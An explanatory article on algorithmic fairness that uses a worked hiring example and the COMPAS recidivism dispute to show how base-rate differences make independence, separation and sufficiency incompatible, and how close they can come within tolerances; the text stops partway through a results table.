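# Fairness under dataset bias: how the correlation between a sensitive attribute and the label limits which fairness criteria a model can meet

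## Groups, labels, base rates and three criteria of fairness

Algorithmic fairness is a field of statistics and computer science that studies whether automated predictions treat groups of people equally. Much of it concerns classifiers, programs that learn from past records to sort people into two classes, such as likely and unlikely to repay a loan. Equal treatment can mean that a classifier selects the same share of each group, makes mistakes at the same rate in each, or gives equally reliable predictions for each. A classifier that meets the first criterion often fails the others. Which criteria it can meet, and how much accuracy it loses in doing so, depend largely on how strongly the predicted outcome correlates with group membership.

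*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) recounts how researchers in the 1960s and 1970s proposed several definitions of a fair educational or employment test and showed that these could not all hold at once. The question of how to define fairness came back in 2016 with a dispute over COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. Critics judged COMPAS by its error rates, while its developer judged it by what its scores meant.

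### From features to decisions

A classifier takes a person's features X, such as the contents of a job application or a credit history, and predicts a label Y. The label is 1 (positive) if the person has the property in question and 0 (negative) if not. The sensitive attribute A, such as sex or race, gives the person's group, which here is either a or b.

Most classifiers condense the features into a single number, the score R, and select everyone whose score exceeds a threshold. The decision Ŷ is 1 for those people and 0 for the rest. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan justify this design in *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*. The best possible score is r(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x), the share of positives among people with features x. A threshold of 1/2 on this score gives the Bayes-optimal classifier, the most accurate one possible with those features. The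 best threshold changes when one kind of mistake is worse than the other. If a lender loses six times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, lending is profitable only when the probability of repayment is above 6/7.

Deleting A from the features does not stop a classifier from using the information in A, because other features carry it too. A visit to one website that slightly more women than men use reveals almost nothing about a person's sex, but a whole browsing history contains many such clues. As Barocas and colleagues point out, a learning algorithm that gains accuracy from the sensitive attribute will reconstruct it from the remaining features. The criteria below therefore apply to a classifier's scores and decisions, regardless of which features it uses.

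### An example with two thousand people

Suppose an employer took on 2,000 people for a probation period, 1,000 from each group, and supervisors recorded at the end whether each person had done the job well. That record is the label. The employer then builds a classifier that predicts it from the application files. Run on the 2,000 people, the classifier gives these counts and rates:

| | Group a | Group b |
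|---|---|---|
| Positive label, selected | 400 | 240 |
| Positive label, rejected | 100 | 60 |
| Negative label, selected | 100 | 140 |
| Negative label, rejected | 400 | 560 |
| Base rate | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| True positive rate (TPR) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| False positive rate (FPR) | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Selection rate | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| False omission rate (FOR) | 0.20 | 0.10 |

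A group's base rate is the share of its members whose label is positive. Here p_a = 0.5 and p_b = 0.3, so the base-rate gap p_a − p_b is 0.2. The true positive rate, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1), is the share of positives that the classifier selects, which is 400 of 500 in group a and 240 of 300 in group b. The false positive rate, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0), is the share of negatives that it selects.

Rates conditioned on the decision, rather than on the label, matter to someone who sees only the decision. The positive predictive value, P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1), is the share of positives among the selected, which is 400 of 500 in group a and 240 of 380 in group b. The false omission rate, P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 0), is the share of positives among the rejected, which is 100 of 500 in group a and 60 of 620 in group b.

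The base rate enters some of these quantities directly. In a group with base rate p,

selection rate = TPR · p + FPR · (1 − p)

PPV = TPR · p / [TPR · p + FPR · (1 − p)].

TPR and FPR are the same in both groups here, so the differences in selection rate and PPV come entirely from the base rate p. Accuracy is also equal, at 800 correct decisions out of 1,000 in each group.

"Positive" means only that the label is 1. In hiring that is the good outcome, so a false positive benefits the applicant. In criminal justice it usually means that the person reoffends, so a false positive harms them.

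### The gap as a correlation

The base-rate gap has a close relative in Pearson's correlation coefficient. Roh, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Fair Training under Correlation Shifts*, use the coefficient to measure bias in a dataset. For a yes/no label and two groups it is

ρ = [P(Y=1, A=a) · P(Y=0, A=b) − P(Y=1, A=b) · P(Y=0, A=a)] / √[P(Y=1) · P(Y=0) · P(A=a) · P(A=b)].

Write π_a and π_b for the groups' shares of the population and p for the overall share of positives. Then P(Y=1, A=a) = π_a p_a, and likewise for the other cells, so the numerator equals π_a π_b [p_a(1 − p_b) − p_b(1 − p_a)]. The two products p_a p_b cancel. What remains is π_a π_b (p_a − p_b), and dividing by the denominator gives

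ρ = (p_a − p_b) · √[π_a π_b / (p(1 − p))].

The square root depends only on the marginals (the group sizes and the overall share of positives). When these are fixed, the correlation is proportional to the gap, as Roh and colleagues prove. In the example, π_a = π_b = 0.5 and p = 0.4, so the square root is about 1.02 and ρ is about 0.20.

The condition on the marginals matters because the same gap in base rates, here 0.2, can give different correlations. If the base rates stay at 50% and 30% but group b shrinks to a tenth of the population, ρ falls to 0.12. If the groups stay equal in size but the base rates fall to 25% and 5%, ρ rises to 0.28. Comparing correlations across datasets can therefore mislead where comparing gaps would not, although the correlation is zero exactly when the gap is zero.

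Gaps of this size occur in real data. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) uses the Broward County data behind the COMPAS dispute and reports recorded reoffending rates of 51% among 3,696 Black defendants and 39% among 2,454 white defendants. The gap is 0.12, and with these group sizes the correlation between race and recorded reoffending is also about 0.12.

### Three criteria and the complaints behind them

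Researchers have proposed dozens of fairness criteria, which Barocas and colleagues reduce to three basic ones. Each requires two variables to be statistically independent (written ⊥). Two of the three require this only among people who share the same value of a third variable, which is written after a bar.

Independence (R ⊥ A) means that the score carries no information about the group. For yes/no decisions, this means equal selection rates, usually called demographic or statistical parity. It addresses the complaint that too few members of a group get the job. The example classifier fails this criterion because its selection rates are 50% and 38%. Auditors often allow some difference, and some authors link a ratio of at least 0.8 between the two selection rates to the "80 percent rule" in US discrimination law. Here the ratio is 0.76, so the classifier fails this looser standard too. Checking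 independence requires no labels. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, give this as the reason many legal and professional frameworks have adopted it.

Critics also object that independence ignores the label. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) point out that an employer could choose carefully in group a and at random in group b and still meet the criterion, provided the percentages selected match. The people chosen at random would then do worse on the job, giving group b an undeserved bad track record. They also object that independence rules out perfect prediction whenever the base rates differ. In the example, a classifier that made no mistakes would select 50% of group a and 30% of group b, a wider difference than the flawed classifier produces. Chouldechova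 finds independence well suited to employment and admissions, where law or policy may require proportional shares, but hard to justify for predicting reoffending.

Separation requires that the score not depend on the group among people with the same label (R ⊥ A | Y). For yes/no decisions, this means equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates, which Hardt and colleagues call equalized odds. Without separation, people can be treated differently even though their own conduct gives no reason for it. For example, of two applicants who would both do the job well, one may have a better chance of selection because of group membership. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) describes the same complaint among people who will not reoffend but whose group receives higher risk scores on average. The paper uses a looser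 condition, which requires only that positives have the same average score in both groups, and that negatives do too.

The example classifier meets separation exactly. It therefore also meets equal opportunity, the part of separation that requires only equal true positive rates and so protects only people who merit the good outcome. A perfect classifier always meets both, whatever the base rates, because its TPR is 1 and its FPR is 0 in every group. Hardt and colleagues count this as a main advantage over independence. But Baer, Gilbert and Wells (2019) argue in *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models* that the appeal to perfect prediction is an artefact of yes/no outcomes and is much weaker when the outcome is continuous. Separation can also be criticised for treating the label as a measure of merit. If the supervisors' ratings were unjust, equalising error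 rates relative to those ratings does not correct the injustice, though the same objection applies to any classifier trained on them.

Sufficiency reverses the roles of label and score, requiring Y ⊥ A | R. Among people with the same score, the share of positives must be the same in both groups, so knowing the group adds no information about the label. If sufficiency fails, the same score corresponds to different shares of positives in the two groups. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that a decision-maker who knows this has a reason to treat two people with identical scores differently.

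Calibration within groups is a stricter form of sufficiency. It requires that P(Y = 1 | R = s, A = g) = s for every score s and each group g, so that 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 are positive in both a and b. Relabelling the values of a sufficient score makes it calibrated. For example, if 40% of the people with a score of 7 out of 10 are positive in both groups, the 7 becomes 0.4. (Chouldechova uses "calibration" for sufficiency itself.) Ordinary training often produces calibrated scores without a constraint requiring it, because the optimal score r(x) is calibrated in every group that the features identify. When Barocas and colleagues trained a standard random forest to predict income from US census data for three states, its scores were close to calibrated for the three largest racial groups and for both sexes.

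For yes/no decisions, sufficiency means equal PPV and equal FOR. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (Benger and Ligett, 2026) calls the pair predictive parity, while Chouldechova and some others use that name for equal PPV alone. A classifier can have equal PPVs and unequal FORs, so "predictive parity" below means that both are equal. The example classifier meets neither condition. Among the people it selects, one in five from group a and more than one in three from group b turn out badly. Group a has grounds to complain about the rejections, because a fifth of its rejected members would have done well, compared with a tenth of group b's.

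A calibrated score can still produce decisions with different PPVs in the two groups once someone applies a threshold to it. Suppose a score is calibrated in both groups and the threshold is 0.5. If half of the selected people in group a have a score of 0.9 and half have a score of 0.6, their PPV is 0.75. If only one in six of the selected people in group b has a 0.9 and the rest have a 0.6, their PPV is 0.65. The PPVs differ even though any given score corresponds to the same probability of a positive label in both groups. Claims that a system is "calibrated" therefore need checking when its output is a yes or a no. If a score satisfies independence or separation, however, every decision made by applying a common threshold to it satisfies the same criterion.

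The employer's classifier therefore meets separation and equal opportunity but fails the other two criteria. Tuning could not make it meet more than one of the three criteria at once as long as the base rates differ and its predictions are informative but imperfect.

### Recorded labels and true labels

All three criteria depend only on the joint distribution of prediction, label and group, which for yes/no decisions is given by the eight counts at the top of the table. The recorded gap of 0.2 could have arisen in several ways that these counts can't distinguish. The two groups may really differ by that much. Or half of group b may have done the job well, with supervisors marking down two in five of those people. This is label bias, in which recorded labels differ from true ones at rates that depend on the group. Or half of b's applicants may have been capable of the job, while the employer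 turned away four in seven of the capable ones before probation and none of the others, which is selection bias. In each case, b's recorded base rate is 30%. *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (Jiang and Nachum, 2019) assumes an unbiased label function that nobody observes and a biased one that generated the dataset. More generally, the dataset comes from the biased distribution, and the unbiased distribution is the one that held before any such distortion. A criterion can hold on one of these distributions and fail on the other. Independence does not involve the label, so wrong labels don't change the selection rates of a given set of people, but they can change TPR, FPR, PPV and FOR. In simulations in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), a predictor stayed calibrated against the biased label however strong the bias became, while its calibration against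 the true label got steadily worse.

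## Why no two of the criteria hold together when base rates differ

The conflicts between independence, separation and sufficiency follow from arithmetic on averages, which applies to any set of labels, recorded or true, and to any prediction method.

### The selection-rate identity

Write SR for a group's selection rate, which is TPR · p + FPR · (1 − p). To compare the two groups, start from SR_a − SR_b, then add and subtract the rate at which the classifier would select group a if it had group b's TPR and FPR. Collecting terms gives

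SR_a − SR_b = p_a (TPR_a − TPR_b) + (1 − p_a)(FPR_a − FPR_b) + (p_a − p_b)(TPR_b − FPR_b).

Selection rates can therefore differ between the two groups because the classifier selects their positives at different rates, because it selects their negatives at different rates, or because one group has a higher proportion of positives and the classifier selects positives more often than negatives. TPR − FPR measures how much more often it selects positives, and is 0 for random selection and 1 for a perfect classifier.

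The employer's classifier has the same TPR (0.8) and the same FPR (0.2) in both groups, so only the term with the base-rate gap is nonzero. That term is the base-rate gap (0.2) times the difference between TPR and FPR (0.6), or 0.12, which equals the difference between the selection rates of 50% and 38%.

Matsui Smola and Smola prove a more general identity of this kind, with whole score distributions in place of rates. They use it and a similar argument about averages to prove all three pairwise conflicts.

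### Independence with separation

Suppose a classifier meets both criteria. Independence makes the left side of the identity zero, and separation removes the differences in TPR and FPR. What remains is

(p_a − p_b)(TPR_b − FPR_b) = 0.

If the base rates differ, TPR_b must equal FPR_b, and by separation the same holds in group a. The classifier then selects good and bad workers at the same rate. For a score, the same argument applies at every threshold t, where "selected" means a score above t. The score then has the same distribution among positives as among negatives, so it carries no information about the label.

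The proof divides by p_a − p_b, so it fails when the base rates are equal. The last term of the identity is then zero, however informative the classifier is. If half of group b had positive labels, as in group a, the employer's classifier would select 50% of each group and meet both criteria without becoming less informative.

This result also limits fair representation learning, a popular technique in which engineers train a program to transform people's features so that the new features don't reveal a person's group, hoping that any model built on them will be fair. Matsui Smola and Smola show that when base rates differ, no model can predict the label from transformed features that satisfy both independence and separation.

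### Separation with sufficiency

Let f(s) be the share of positives among people with score s. Under sufficiency, f is the same function in both groups. The average of f(S) over all members of a group is the group's share of positives, which is 0.5 in group a and 0.3 in group b.

Separation gives people with the same label the same distribution of scores in both groups. The average of f(S) is therefore some number m₁ among the positives of either group, and some number m₀ among the negatives of either group. In each group g,

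p_g = p_g m₁ + (1 − p_g) m₀.

Subtracting group b's equation from group a's leaves

p_a − p_b = (p_a − p_b)(m₁ − m₀).

If the base rates differ, dividing the last equation by their difference gives m₁ − m₀ = 1. Both numbers are averages of shares, so they lie between 0 and 1, and the only solution is m₁ = 1 and m₀ = 0. Every positive then has a score at which everyone is positive, and every negative has a score at which nobody is, so the prediction is perfect. If the base rates are equal, the last equation is 0 = 0 and doesn't restrict m₁ and m₀.

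Barocas and colleagues had already proved that this conflict exists, assuming that every combination of group, score and label occurs, which rules out perfect scores. The newer proof drops this assumption and shows that perfect prediction is the only exception.

### Independence with sufficiency

Sufficiency makes each group's average of f(S) equal to its base rate. Independence gives both groups the same distribution of scores, and therefore the same average of f(S). A score can therefore meet both criteria only if the base rates are equal.

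Even a perfect classifier violates independence, because its selection rates equal the base rates, which differ between groups. A constant score satisfies independence but violates sufficiency, because the same score corresponds to a 50% chance of a positive label in group a and a 30% chance in group b.

Independence conflicts with sufficiency only when sufficiency is required in full, because equal PPVs alone are compatible with independence. Suppose the employer selects 400 of the 1,000 people in each group, and 280 of those 400 do well. Both groups then have a selection rate of 40% and a PPV of 0.7. Sufficiency still fails, because 220 of the 600 people rejected in group a would have done well, compared with 20 of 600 in group b.

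### How far apart the selection rates must be

For yes/no decisions, the criteria also conflict in how much they require selection rates to differ between groups. Independence requires equal selection rates. *Equalized Odds Implies Partially Equalized Outcomes Under Realistic Assumptions* (McNamara, 2019) proves that under separation, the difference in selection rates equals the difference in base rates multiplied by TPR − FPR. If an informative but imperfect classifier satisfies separation, its selection rates therefore still differ between groups, but by less than the base rates do.

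Sufficiency pushes the selection rates further apart than the base rates. A group's positives are either among the selected or among the rejected, so p = PPV · SR + FOR · (1 − SR). If both groups have the same PPV and the same FOR, subtracting gives

p_a − p_b = (PPV − FOR)(SR_a − SR_b).

For an informative but imperfect classifier, PPV − FOR is between 0 and 1, so selection rates must differ by more than the base rates do.

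| Criterion | Required difference in selection rates | With a base-rate gap of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | 0 | 0 |
| Separation | (p_a − p_b)(TPR − FPR) | 0.12, if TPR = 0.8 and FPR = 0.2 |
| Sufficiency | (p_a − p_b) / (PPV − FOR) | 0.33, if PPV = 0.8 and FOR = 0.2 |

To achieve sufficiency without changing its decisions about group a, the employer would have to select about 167 people from group b instead of 380. About 133 of b's 300 good workers would get the job, down from 240, so b's TPR would fall from 0.80 to 0.44.

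### The theorem for scores

Kleinberg and colleagues proved their theorem for risk scores in 2016. In their model, a procedure, which can be human judgement or software, sorts people into bins by their features and gives every bin a score. They assume the procedure already has the exact share of positives for every combination of features. More data or a better learning method therefore can't remove the conflict unless new features make perfect prediction possible.

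The procedure must satisfy calibration within groups and the paper's looser version of separation, which compares only average scores. This version consists of two "balance" conditions, one for positives and one for negatives. Even with the looser version, all three conditions can hold together only if the base rates are equal or the features allow perfect prediction.

The proof has a simple geometric form. Let x be the average score of the negatives and y the average score of the positives. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so (1 − p)x + py = p, or

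y = 1 − x · (1 − p)/p.

This equation gives a line for each group, and balance requires the same x and y in both, so any solution must lie on both lines. With base rates of 0.5 and 0.3, the slopes are −1 and about −2.3, and the lines meet only at x = 0, y = 1, where every negative scores 0 and every positive scores 1. If the base rates are equal, the two lines coincide, and every point on them satisfies the equations. It is then always possible to give everyone the shared base rate as their score.

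Relaxing the conditions slightly doesn't remove the conflict. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that a score can come close to meeting all three only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. *Mapping the Tradeoffs and Limitations of Algorithmic Fairness* (Benger and Ligett) studies relaxed versions of separation and sufficiency.

### The formula for decisions

Chouldechova reached a similar result for yes/no decisions by way of a formula. In a group with base rate p, true positives make up a share p · TPR of the group and false positives a share (1 − p) · FPR. The ratio of false to true positives is also (1 − PPV)/PPV. Writing FNR for the false negative rate, 1 − TPR, and solving for FPR gives

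FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

Suppose both groups in the employer's example had a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2. The FPR would be 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 in group a and 3/7 × 0.25 × 0.8 ≈ 0.09 in group b. Negatives in group a would be more than twice as likely to get the job as negatives in group b, only because group a has a higher proportion of positives.

The same formula can be rearranged as a rule for updating odds:

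PPV/(1 − PPV) = p/(1 − p) × TPR/FPR.

The base-rate odds are what an observer would expect of a person before seeing the decision, and TPR/FPR measures how strong the evidence from selection is. The employer's classifier multiplies the odds by four in both groups, but the PPVs differ because the groups start from different odds. Group a goes from 1:1 to 4:1, a PPV of 0.80, while group b goes from 3:7 to 12:7, a PPV of 0.63.

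When base rates differ, equal PPVs and equal error rates can coexist only in a few unusual cases. Matsui Smola and Smola show that a classifier that selects anyone can achieve both only if it has no true positives or no false positives. A very cautious employer could have no false positives. With a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0 in both groups, both PPVs are 1. Full sufficiency would still fail, since the FOR would be 0.17 in group a and 0.08 in group b.

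### A weaker condition than calibration

These conflicts might arise because calibration requires too much. Besides comparing groups, it requires scores to be accurate as probabilities, which is arguably a separate matter from fairness. In *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*, Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024) tested whether a weaker condition, base rate tracking, would avoid the conflict. It requires only that the average score minus the base rate be the same in every group. If one group's base rate is ten points higher than another's, its average score should be ten points higher too.

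Every calibrated score tracks base rates, because its average in each group equals that group's base rate. The converse is false, as a six-person example in the paper shows. In one group, two of the three people are positive and everyone has a score of 5/6. In the other group, one of the three is positive and everyone has a score of 1/2. The average score is 1/6 above the base rate in both groups, so the scores track base rates but are not calibrated.

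The conflict survives the weakening. Let x again be the average score among negatives, and let z be the average shortfall from 1 among positives. A group's average score minus its base rate then works out as

x − p(x + z).

The balance conditions give both groups the same x and z. Base rate tracking makes the whole expression equal across groups, so p_a(x + z) = p_b(x + z). Therefore, either the base rates are equal, or x and z are both zero and the score is perfect. Stewart and colleagues get the same result when they use the ratio of average score to base rate instead of the difference.

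Miconi had earlier studied the ratio for yes/no decisions in *The impossibility of “fairness”* (2017), where it is the selection rate divided by the base rate. Someone might call a classifier equally harsh to two groups if this ratio is the same for both. The employer's classifier has equal error rates in the two groups, but its ratio is 1.00 in group a and 1.27 in group b.

These theorems all apply the competing criteria to the same prediction. Stewart and colleagues mention a way around the theorems from Reich and Vijaykumar, who require the score to be calibrated and the decisions based on it to have equal error rates.

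### The COMPAS dispute

The COMPAS score runs from 1 to 10. The journalists behind ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* obtained scores from 2013 and 2014 for people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and matched them with later criminal records. They counted a score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending and a new arrest within two years as reoffending. The counts they published give these rates:

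| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| Rated higher-risk (selection rate) | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |
| False omission rate | 35% | 29% |

ProPublica objected to the error rates. Among people with no new arrest, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a higher-risk rating. Among people who reoffended, white defendants were far more likely to have a low-risk rating. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that a higher-risk rating meant about the same for both groups, as the similar PPVs indicate. Chouldechova found the scores approximately calibrated and the PPVs equal at the cutoffs of interest.

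Both sides had their facts right, but the base rates ruled out a score that would have satisfied both. If the PPV and false negative rate for Black defendants had matched those for white defendants, the false positive rate would still have been 38% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants, by Chouldechova's formula. If the false positive and false negative rates had matched instead, the PPV would have been 70% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants, so a higher-risk rating would have implied a different chance of reoffending in each group.

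The selection rates fit the same pattern. They differ by 24 percentage points, twice the base-rate gap, and roughly equal predictive values tend to widen the difference in this way. Miconi points out that COMPAS rated more Black defendants as higher-risk than went on to reoffend, while the reverse was true for white defendants. In the selection-rate identity, with Black defendants as group a, about 10 of the 24 points come from the difference in true positive rates, about 10 from the difference in false positive rates, and only 3.5 directly from the base-rate gap.

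Chouldechova considers three ways to rebalance such a tool, each of which gives up one of the equalities. If the PPVs stay equal, equalising the false positive rates would raise the false negative rate for Black defendants to around 70%, while equalising the false negative rates would leave the false positive rates unequal. Chouldechova suggests that, at least in some cases, it is best to let the PPVs differ and equalise both error rates, for example by using a different cutoff for each group.

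The error rates matter because a higher-risk rating can bring a harsher penalty. If a court gave everyone with that rating the maximum sentence and everyone else the minimum, Black defendants who never reoffended would serve longer on average than white defendants who never reoffended. The difference would be the gap in false positive rates multiplied by the gap between the two sentences. Criminal history doesn't fully account for the disparity. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a higher-risk rating were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, and still 1.7 times as high after Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge.

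According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), a mistake in constructing ProPublica's dataset inflated the overall two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting the mistake hardly changes the error rates, but it changes the predictive values, which depend on the base rate. With the published error rates held fixed, the PPV for all defendants falls from 61% to about 52%. The groups' error rates, which ProPublica criticised, are therefore more reliable than the predictive values used in Northpointe's defence.

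Test theorists encountered such conflicts decades before COMPAS. In *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018) traced the history of fairness definitions in educational and employment testing and found some identical to those now in use.

### What follows from the theorems

The theorems take the labels as given, so the result of Kleinberg and colleagues holds whether the labels are accurate or prejudiced. In the earlier example, supervisors marked down two in five of group b's good workers. If they did so at random, the true base rates are equal, and a classifier with a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.2 on the true labels would meet all three criteria on those labels. Measured against the recorded labels, its PPV would be 0.80 in group a and 0.48 in group b. An auditor with access only to the records would therefore find a conflict between the criteria that the supervisors'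 marking had created.

Chouldechova raises this concern about COMPAS. The records contain arrests, and many offences never lead to one. In the FBI statistics the paper cites, police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. Some defendants labelled as not reoffending probably did reoffend. If the chance of being caught differs by race, the recorded base rates and every rate computed from them could be misleading.

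Accurate labels would not make the gap acceptable either. A real difference in reoffending or job performance may result from unequal schooling, policing or opportunity. The algebra can't determine whether anyone should tolerate that, or which criterion to give up. Kleinberg and colleagues decline to recommend one, while Matsui Smola and Smola suggest choosing by setting, so a court might prioritize error rates and an employer might prioritize selection rates.

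A proof that some disparity is unavoidable also doesn't justify a particular one. When base rates differ and PPVs are equal, at least one error rate must differ between groups, but the tool's designer still has some control over which error rates differ and by how much. Miconi warns against using the incompatibility to excuse obvious injustices, since a measured bias may well be real discrimination.

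Equal base rates would make the three criteria compatible but would not guarantee fairness. Matsui Smola and Smola prove that if the distribution of features differs between two groups, then whenever all the criteria in a finite list of comparisons between group averages hold, another criterion of this kind fails. They call this the Pokémon theorem, and it applies even when the base rates are the same.

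## How close the criteria can come to holding together

Auditors rarely ask for exact equality, since any two finite groups differ a little by chance. A criterion holds within a tolerance ε if the rates it compares differ by at most ε. With ε = 0.05, for example, selection rates of 40% and 36% satisfy independence. The impossibility proofs cover only exact equality, so they do not show whether two criteria can both hold within ε. That depends on how large the violations have to be, which depends on the size of the base-rate gap.

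### Independence and separation within a tolerance

Roh and colleagues prove that if a classifier meets both independence and separation within ε, then in each group

|p_a − p_b| · |TPR − FPR| ≤ 2ε.

The inequality follows from the selection-rate identity. The difference in selection rates is at most ε. The two error-rate terms together are also at most ε, because they form a weighted average of the differences in TPR and FPR. The remaining term, the base-rate gap times TPR − FPR, is therefore at most 2ε.

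| Base-rate gap | Smallest possible ε if TPR − FPR = 0.6 | Largest possible TPR − FPR if ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.015 | no limit |
| 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.12 | 0.25 |

A perfect classifier passes at ε = 0.05 when the gap is 0.05, because its selection rates differ by exactly that amount. With a gap of 0.4, a classifier that passes is closer to random selection than to perfect prediction.

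The employer's classifier has a gap of 0.2 and a TPR − FPR of 0.6, so the smallest ε it can reach is 0.06. At present it meets separation exactly, and its selection rates differ by 0.12. Suppose the employer became slightly stricter with group a, so that a's TPR fell to 0.74 and its FPR to 0.14. The selection rates would then be 44% and 38%, and the groups would differ by 0.06 in selection rate, TPR and FPR. The classifier would be as informative as before, but half of the disparity would have moved from the selection rates to the error rates.

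A tolerance in percentage points becomes lax when a classifier selects few people. Selection rates of 4% and 1% pass at ε = 0.05, although one is four times the other and they would fail the 80 percent rule.

Roh and colleagues also checked the role of correlation by simulating a wide range of classifiers on two synthetic datasets, one with a low correlation between label and group and one with a high correlation. The classifiers on the low-correlation data reached better combinations of accuracy and fairness when fairness was measured on both criteria at once.

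### The frontier between fairness and predictive signal

Matsui Smola and Smola give each criterion its own tolerance. For yes/no decisions, let ε be the difference in selection rates and ρ the larger of the differences in TPR and FPR. They call |TPR − FPR| the predictive signal and prove that in each group

signal ≤ (ε + ρ) / |p_a − p_b|.

When the two violations are equal, the bound becomes the inequality of Roh and colleagues. It also applies to scores and learned features, where a distance between whole distributions replaces the difference between rates.

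On a graph with the total violation ε + ρ on the horizontal axis and signal on the vertical axis, the bound is a straight line through the origin, and no classifier can lie above it. The line's slope is one divided by the gap, so it is 20 for a gap of 0.05 and 2.5 for a gap of 0.4.

Every classifier that meets separation exactly lies on the line. Its ρ is zero, and its selection rates differ by the gap times the signal. The employer's classifier, for instance, has a total violation of 0.12 and a signal of 0.12/0.2 = 0.6.

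The employer can move down the line by rejecting some applicants at random, whatever the classifier predicts. If it rejects a random half, TPR falls from 0.8 to 0.4 and FPR from 0.2 to 0.1 in both groups, so separation still holds. The signal halves to 0.3, and the difference in selection rates halves to 0.06. Rejecting a larger random share moves the employer further down the line, until it rejects everyone and reaches the origin.

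The line is attainable only up to the most informative classifier that satisfies separation. Beyond that point, more signal requires unequal error rates, and the best possible trade-off falls below the line by an amount that depends on the data. Matsui Smola and Smola compute this trade-off with a linear program, an optimization problem in which the objective and the constraints are all weighted sums. A model first estimates the probability of a positive label for people it was not trained on. Each group then gets its own threshold, drawn at random from a list of candidates, and the program sets the probability of drawing each one. A group's TPR, FPR and selection rate are averages over the candidates, so they are weighted sums of these drawing probabilities. For each budget β, the program finds the drawing probabilities that give the most signal while keeping ε + ρ at or below β. Hardt and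 colleagues had already used a separate randomized threshold for each group to minimize errors under exact separation.

### Tests on income and recidivism data

Matsui Smola and Smola ran the program on three datasets, with ten random splits of each. The datasets were COMPAS and two on income, the standard benchmark Adult and the 2018 American Community Survey (ACS) data for California.

| | Adult | COMPAS | ACS, California |
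|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | men and women | Black and white defendants | white and non-white respondents |
| Base-rate gap | 0.199 | 0.132 | 0.086 |
| Most signal in each group | 0.63 and 0.73 | 0.37 and 0.31 | 0.64 and 0.64 |
| Most signal with exact separation | 0.63 | 0.31 | 0.64 |

In every split of every dataset, the most signal possible under exact separation equalled the most that any threshold achieved in the harder-to-predict group. Separation therefore reduced signal only in the group that was easier to predict.

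Multiplying the gap by the signal gives the difference in selection rates that remains under exact separation. It is about 0.13 on Adult, 0.05 on the ACS data and 0.04 on COMPAS. COMPAS has the smallest difference, despite a larger gap than the ACS data, because reoffending is hard to predict. A weak predictor comes close to satisfying both criteria partly because its predictions carry little information about the label.

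The experiments show whether thresholds fitted on one set of people stay balanced on another. They can't confirm or refute that no classifier lies above the line, because that follows from algebra. At the point of exact separation, the total violation on new people was 1.09 times what the line requires on Adult and 1.005 times on the ACS data. It was 1.87 times on COMPAS, but that dataset has so few defendants that this could be chance.

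Matsui Smola and Smola also tested three methods of fair representation learning. They trained an ordinary classifier on each set of transformed features and varied how heavily each method weighted fairness against accuracy. Most of the results fell well below the line, so these classifiers were more unfair than they needed to be for the signal they kept. But the transformed features had not lost much information. When the linear program set thresholds on scores built from them, it kept at least 93% of the signal it kept with the original features. This suggests that much of the shortfall came from how the ordinary classifier turned the features into decisions. It doesn't show that the features hide group membership, because the program uses group membership directly.

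A fourth method, exponentiated gradient, imposes the constraint during training. Under tight tolerances, its violation was at most 8% larger than the program's for the same signal on Adult, but up to 89% larger on the ACS data.

### Adding equal predictive values

A classifier can come close to equal PPVs at the same time, but with a larger trade-off. In *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, Jiang and Dobriban (2025) aim to keep differences in selection rate, TPR, FPR and PPV all within 0.05. They set no limit on differences in false omission rate, so this covers only half of sufficiency.

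Their method adjusts the decisions of a model that already exists:

1. Train a model to score people, using 30% of the data.
2. On another 35%, record the TPR and FPR that each threshold gives in each group. Randomizing between thresholds, or between a threshold and a coin flip, also makes the points in between available.
3. Choose one such point for each group so that overall accuracy is as high as possible and every difference is within its tolerance. PPV is a ratio, which a linear program can't handle directly. The method therefore fixes a central value, requires each group's PPV to lie within 0.025 of it, and solves the program. It repeats this for 1,000 central values and keeps the best solution.
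4. If no solution exists, widen all the tolerances by the smallest common factor that produces one.
5. Build a classifier that reaches the chosen points, altering as few decisions at random as possible.

Jiang and Dobriban tested the result on the remaining 35% and repeated the procedure 50 times. Their ACSIncome data cover about 1.7 million people across the United States. The table gives averages before and after the adjustment. For five groups, each difference is between the highest and lowest groups.

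| | COMPAS, two racial groups | ACSIncome, two sexes | ACSIncome, five racial groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 68% → 61% | 79% → 75% | 79% → 69% |
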